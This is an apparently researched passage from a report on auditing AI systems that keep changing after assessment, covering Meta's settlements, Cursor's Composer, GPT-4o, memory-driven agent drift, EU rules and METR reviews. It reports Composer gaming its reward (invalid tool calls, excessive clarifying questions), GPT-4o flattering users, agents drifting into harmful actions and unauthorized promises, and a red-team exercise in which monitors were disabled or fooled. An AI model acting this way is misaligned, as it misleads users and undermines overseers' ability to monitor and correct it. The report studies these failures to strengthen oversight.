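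If the oversight did lapse as planned, Meta no longer has to meet the settlement's coverage targets or show its results to a reviewer, although the Fair Housing Act still applies. The correction was much weaker for job and credit adverts, where Meta had no binding targets, which is a reason to keep checking. Researchers can repeat the paired-advert test at any time, and they already have a baseline from when the targets were in force, so they could detect a large change in how well VRS works.

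### The 2026 settlement over teenagers

Two months after that date, Meta accepted a new independent auditor in a different case. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) announced Meta's agreement with 51 attorneys general, who had accused the company of designing Instagram and Facebook to make children and teenagers use them compulsively. Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. The trade publication PPC Land reported that the court entered the judgment on 26 August 2026 and that it took effect the next day.

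The auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years, according to Fortune (2026). The California Attorney General promises the auditor "expansive access to information and resources", regular reporting, and the right to take concerns to the attorneys general. If kept, these promises would give the auditor much more than Guidehouse had.

Most of the published terms, however, limit how teenagers use the apps rather than what the feed learns to show them. Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift. Meta must also hide the number of likes from them and turn off notifications at night and during school hours. An auditor could check many of these rules with a few test accounts, because the rules stay the same however the feed changes. But they would not necessarily prevent a system from learning to influence its users.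 On the news app, for example, users could easily get hooked even with a two-hour daily limit.

Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) presents the limits as a new industry standard and urges TikTok and YouTube to adopt them, arguing that teenagers restricted on one app move to another. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour. Because teenagers may switch apps, a fall in the time they spend on Instagram would not show that they were spending less time on personalized feeds overall.

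Two terms relate more directly to the feed. Meta must maintain, review and improve its existing measures to protect teenagers from harmful content, which could give the auditor a reason to examine recommendations. It must also offer users under 18 a feed that isn't personalized. The published summary includes no target for what the personalized feed may recommend, so the auditor has no equivalent of the variance thresholds to check.

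The non-personalized feed could still help an auditor detect influence, because its users would be a little like a held-back group. The auditor could track whether their habits diverged from those of teenagers on the personalized feed. But teenagers who choose the non-personalized feed will probably already differ from the rest. A fair comparison would require Meta to assign the two feeds at random to teenagers who agreed to take part, and to keep the assignment in place for months.

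## What carries over to frontier models that update themselves

The job site chooses between two adverts. A chatbot chooses every word of its reply, and an AI agent also acts for its user by running programs, sending emails or buying things. The most capable general-purpose systems of this kind, known as frontier models, can drift after an assessment in several ways:

| What changes | Example | How often | Who gets the change |
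|---|---|---|---|
| The model's weights, through training on users' responses | Cursor's coding model | As often as every five hours | All users |
| Notes or instructions that an agent saves for itself | An office assistant that remembers past emails | After any task | One user or organization |
| Weights, instructions or tools, through a developer's release | OpenAI's GPT-4o | Five major updates in its first year | All users |

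Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. The routes overlap because a developer may use people's ratings to train its next release.

### A coding model retrained every five hours

Cursor makes a code editor with built-in AI, including its own coding model, Composer. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained in March 2026 how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions. Coding models usually learn in simulated environments, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person giving the instructions. Cursor therefore uses real people:

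1. Users work with the current version, and Cursor collects billions of tokens from these sessions. A token is a word or part of a word.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. Engineers run the new version through a set of tests, including the company's own CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, the new version goes live.

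One cycle takes about five hours, which allows about 1,750 versions a year. The short cycle also helps the training, which works best on data from the version it is about to change. Older data increases the risk of pushing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In live A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these modest gains.

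They also describe two cases of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The first involved tool calls, the commands that Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. If a success earned +1 and a failure −1, a task with a 30% chance of success would be worth −0.4 on average, so an invalid call, which counted as zero, would be better. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as bad outcomes. An auditor who read only the reward formula would have missed the problem, because the fault was in the choice of training data.

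In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward depended on the code it wrote and it could not lose points for code it didn't write. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in the reward discouraged asking too many, and the share of responses with edits began to fall steeply. Cursor's engineers noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

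As with the job site's small updates, comparing each version only with the last one could miss a decline like this. If every version edited 0.5% less often than the one before it, the model would edit about half as often after 30 days and 144 versions.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make reward hacking harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas people who are trying to finish their work complain. Complaints reveal only the faults that users notice and dislike, though. Users may not notice a security hole in code that runs properly, and they may enjoy flattery.

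### A flattering update that passed its tests

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its updates with several rewards, for qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answers. This update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and recent data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. This is a good reason to assess planned changes together as well as individually, as the FDA asks device manufacturers to do.

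The tests before release generally looked good. They covered skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and safety, though the safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. In a small A/B test, people seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy. Its measures included thumbs-up ratings, which were also part of the training reward, and a model trained to win approval tends to do well on a test that measures it. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, adds that the update relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

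By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so the faulty version could reach a great many people in those few days.

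Williams and colleagues had already shown that training a chatbot on simulated users' approval can make it harmful. The GPT-4o update suggests that real users' ratings can also push a model toward harmful behaviour, although OpenAI changed too much at once to isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI then started adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a release over bad behaviour even if the A/B results were good.

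### Agents that learn from their own notes

Many agents save notes about past tasks and look up the relevant ones when a new task arrives. These notes can change an agent's behavior without changing its weights, so the model's version number would not reveal the change.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large Chinese model. The agent worked through ordinary software problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had used. It refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code without these notes, but only 54.4% with them. The share of harmful requests it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the notes, it neither refused nor succeeded.

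Drift through memory can be sudden. Shao and colleagues tested an agent in a customer service simulation after every ten rounds of conversation. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it became much less safe. According to the logs, it had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund, and had then started to treat refunds as a way to get good ratings. Each test used only ten questions, so the size of the change is uncertain, but its cause is fairly clear from the logs.

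Drift through the weights was more gradual. When the same researchers had a model set itself coding tasks and train on its attempts to solve them, its safety declined over 200 training steps. An auditor who checks at fixed intervals is therefore more likely to catch this kind of drift early than a change caused by one misleading memory.

The memories don't have to be about anything harmful. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models experience of harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, then tested them on harmful ones. All seven became less safe. To check that longer prompts were not the cause, the researchers also replaced the remembered experience with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the share of harmful web tasks that two of the models carried out:

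| Model | No experience | Harmless experience | Extra instructions instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |

Zhao and colleagues attribute this to such notes describing how to get things done but seldom when to stop. None of the models recovered with more experience. Adding memories of refusals made the agents safer but also led them to refuse harmless requests.

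Personalization can cause similar errors. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents whose memories contained preferences such as cost-consciousness or impatience. These preferences affected the agents' choice of tool settings in tasks where the preferences were irrelevant. Across eight models, the settings got worse in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% when the memories were neutral. The researchers refined their scenarios to provoke the problem, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower. But the finding means that two people using the same version of a model may have agents with different faults, and an assessor who tests the model with an empty memory would miss these faults.

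Simple remedies have helped only partly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions, it refused 66.9% of harmful requests, still below the original 99.4%. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends separate controls over which memories an agent may write, how long it keeps them, when it retrieves them and how it deletes them.

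### Version records and fixed baselines

Keeping a record of each version works for language models, but the record has to include more than the weights. OpenAI's first fix for GPT-4o, for example, changed only the system prompt. For an agent, the record also has to include the contents of its memory and the list of available tools at the time of each action.

Storage should be manageable for a company that trains frontier models. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, so saving a full copy every five hours would need about 1,750 terabytes a year. Notes take up far less space, but they contain personal data, so erasure requests could leave gaps in the record.

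Saved versions let an auditor compare the current system with a fixed baseline. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) shows why this is necessary. In the study, an agent with memory processed 1,867 emails from one Enron mailbox, dating from the period leading up to the energy company's collapse. Its violations, such as leaks of private information, accumulated over time, but so did those of an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive. A chart of the first agent's violations alone would have exaggerated the effect of its memory.

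To separate the two causes, Al-Tawaha and colleagues saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and tested each copy with the same 40 requests. The agent could not save anything from these tests to its memory. The researchers counted a violation only if the agent with memory behaved unsafely, the agent without memory behaved safely on the same request, and the unsafe content could be traced to a memory.

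Measured this way, violations generally became more common as memory grew. In two invented workplaces, a medical practice and a university office, the rate reached about 30% to 50% for designs that searched widely through old memories, but mostly stayed at 10% to 20% for a design that favoured recent ones. The test requests were chosen because they had caused trouble in a pilot, so these rates do not measure how often violations happen in normal use.

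Harmless records can combine into a harmful answer. In one example, an agent processed two emails offering severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 to different employees and summarized them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000, which nobody had authorized.

The betting test also works with a fixed baseline. Suppose an auditor repeatedly gives the certified and current versions of Shao and colleagues' coding agent one randomly chosen harmful request each, and bets half the stake each time that only the certified version will refuse. At their refusal rates of 99.4% and 54.4%, respectively, the test would raise an alarm after about 17 pairs of requests.

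### Held-back groups and staged release

A developer can keep a small group of users on an older version for a month while everyone else gets the updates. At Cursor's pace, comparing the two groups would measure the combined effect of about 144 versions, including changes too small to detect from one version to the next. For agents, the held-back group could use the current model with a frozen or empty memory, which would isolate the effect of memory.

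Keeping a group of users on the old version is useful only if the developer measures the right outcome. If OpenAI had compared thumbs-up ratings, the flattering GPT-4o might have looked better than the old version for as long as the test ran. Asking people later whether the advice had worked out would have been a better check. The developer should still give the held-back users urgent security fixes and record those fixes as a change to the baseline.

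Staged release suits a fast cycle because coding users react quickly. Cursor typically gets feedback within an hour of an edit, so a small first group could reveal a common fault before everyone else gets the new version. Detecting rare faults takes much more data. A fault that affects one conversation in 10,000 has a 95% chance of occurring at least once in about 30,000 conversations, and someone still has to recognize it.

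A short trial with new accounts would also miss problems that depend on memory, since a model that behaves well with a week of notes may not do so with a year of them. Before a release, engineers could run the new model on saved memories of different ages, as Al-Tawaha and colleagues did with their copies.

### Where replay and propensity weighting fail

Replaying an agent that uses outside tools takes far more than a saved model. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) re-runs an agent from the moment before an action, with one memory altered, to find out whether that memory caused the action. For a fair comparison, both runs need the same model version, sampling settings and random seed, and the tools and environment must be in the same state. Each suspected memory needs its own run, so the method is too slow for live use.

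Researchers can restore all of this in a laboratory, but an auditor can't return an airline's website to last spring's fares. The auditor can instead feed the agent the responses that its tools gave in the original run. This works until the re-run agent does something the original did not, such as opening a different page, because the log contains no response for that action. Recorded responses can help to check a log, but often can't show what the agent would have done with a different memory.

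Propensity weighting has a different problem. A language model writes one token at a time, so a reply's weight is the product of the ratios between the certified and current models' probabilities for each token, just as the weight for a user's history multiplies over visits. Suppose the certified model gives every token in a 1,000-token reply a probability 1% higher than the current model does. The reply's weight is then

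1.01¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 21,000

and it can drown out thousands of others. If every probability were 1% lower, the weight would be about 0.00004 and the reply would hardly count.

Differences that go in both directions do less damage because they partly cancel. If each token's ratio is randomly 1% above or below one, 10,000 replies still provide about as much information as 9,000 would with no differences. If the differences are 10%, about 21,000 replies provide only as much information as a single reply would. The method might therefore work for two versions a few hours apart, but it would be of little use for comparing today's model with one certified months ago.

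An auditor with a saved copy of the certified model doesn't need its weights to find out how it would respond. For example, the auditor can compare how often two versions of Composer make edits by giving both the same recorded requests and counting the edits. But the log doesn't show how users would have reacted to replies they never saw. The auditor can learn that from a held-back group.

### Deciding what to measure

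On the job site, an auditor can track one number, the gap between the groups' chances of seeing the higher-paid advert. No single number is enough for a chatbot, because it could treat groups unequally when helping with job applications but not when answering medical questions, or the reverse. It also phrases each answer differently, so somebody has to sort the answers into categories, such as refusals or flattery, before counting them.

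Another language model usually does the sorting. In Al-Tawaha and colleagues' tests, the automated judge's labels matched people's about 91% of the time. A judge that mislabels 9% of answers from both versions shrinks a real difference between them by about a fifth but does not create one. But if the developer replaces the judge halfway through, differences in how the new judge labels answers may look like a change in the model. The auditor should keep the old judge or have the new one relabel the old answers.

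Auditors can track many measures at once without needing a lot of data. With thresholds strict enough for 1,000 simultaneous betting tests, detecting the fall in the coding agent's refusals would take about 55 pairs instead of 17. Thinking of the right measure beforehand is harder. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, but they had no release test for it.

### Audit findings that expire

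Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that an accurate audit of a frontier system can become misleading within days or weeks. They propose that every finding state the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when an important one fails.

They would also match the frequency of checks to the speed of change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance and safety culture, in thorough periodic reviews, with an extra review after a major release or a serious incident. Automated monitoring would cover whatever changes fastest, including the model's behaviour and settings.

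For Composer, a finding might hold as long as Cursor keeps the same reward, tests every version before release and keeps the rate of edits within 10% of the certified version's. When Composer asked too many clarifying questions, the finding would have ended once the rate of edits fell below that range. Cursor's change to the reward to fix the problem would also have ended it, so an auditor would have had to examine both the problem and the fix.

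Conditions like these would be of little use if only the company could check whether they still held. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which depend on how much auditors can check for themselves. The lowest matches the best current practice. At the highest, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels are not yet feasible. Under the proposal, regulators would still have to decide what a company may do with a product while a finding has lapsed. Cursor could go back to the last version that met the conditions, but doing the same with an agent could erase months of memory that its user may not want to lose.

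### EU rules on updates to general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act treats updates to general-purpose models differently from updates to high-risk systems. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's summary of the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, explains that anything the original developer does to a model after its main training run belongs to the same model's lifecycle. The developer's fine-tuning therefore does not create a new model, even after release. The rules for general-purpose models have no direct equivalent of the substantial modification that can force a new assessment of a high-risk hiring tool, so the developer's existing duties continue.

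A company that modifies someone else's model can become the legal provider of the modified version, with duties that cover only its modification. The guidelines' indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For a system that updates constantly, the outcome would depend on whether regulators count updates separately or together. If each update used 0.1% of the original computing power and one ran every five hours, the total would pass the threshold in ten weeks, though no single update would come close to it.

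The Commission's voluntary Code of Practice contains additional commitments for developers whose models pose "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. These developers report to the AI Office on each model's risks and describe the conditions under which their case for accepting those risks would no longer hold. If a change materially undermines that case, they must update the report, before release if the change is deliberate. They also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

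This is close to what Brundage and colleagues propose, except that the developer makes the first judgment about whether a change is material. Learning from users is also hard to classify as a deliberate change, because the developer chooses to run the training but not what the model learns from it. At Cursor's pace, a developer would produce nearly 900 versions in six months, and it could go a long time without a thorough review if it treated each one as immaterial.

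### How much a periodic review can establish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has published reviews that show what outsiders can learn at different levels of access. The reviews concern catastrophic risk rather than drift from user feedback, but an auditor of a changing model would face the same limits.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assessed the company's models as they stood on 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined the claim that misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend, posed a low catastrophic risk. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review but made no redactions.

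The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. A reviewer who has only the company's report can test its reasoning but must trust the company for most of the facts. A capable model may also recognize that it is being assessed and behave differently, a limitation Anthropic acknowledges in its report. The review came out on 20 October, 97 days after the date it covered. That delay might be acceptable for a review of a company's safety procedures, but Cursor could have released more than 460 versions of Composer in that time.

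More access produced a sharper result. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR used a private version of the report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The public can't fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying it could help competitors.

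METR has also tried dating its findings more precisely. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March. Readers can see which period the conclusions apply to, but they can't learn from the report whether an important condition changed the day after that period ended.

Reviewers can also test a company's monitoring directly. METR (2026) reported in June that one of its researchers had spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR therefore concluded that current models would find such an attack very hard. It considers regular assessments of a whole company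 much more promising than assessments of one model at its public release. For a system that changes every few hours, a test of the monitors can also remain informative after that day's version is replaced, at least until newer models become better at evading them.
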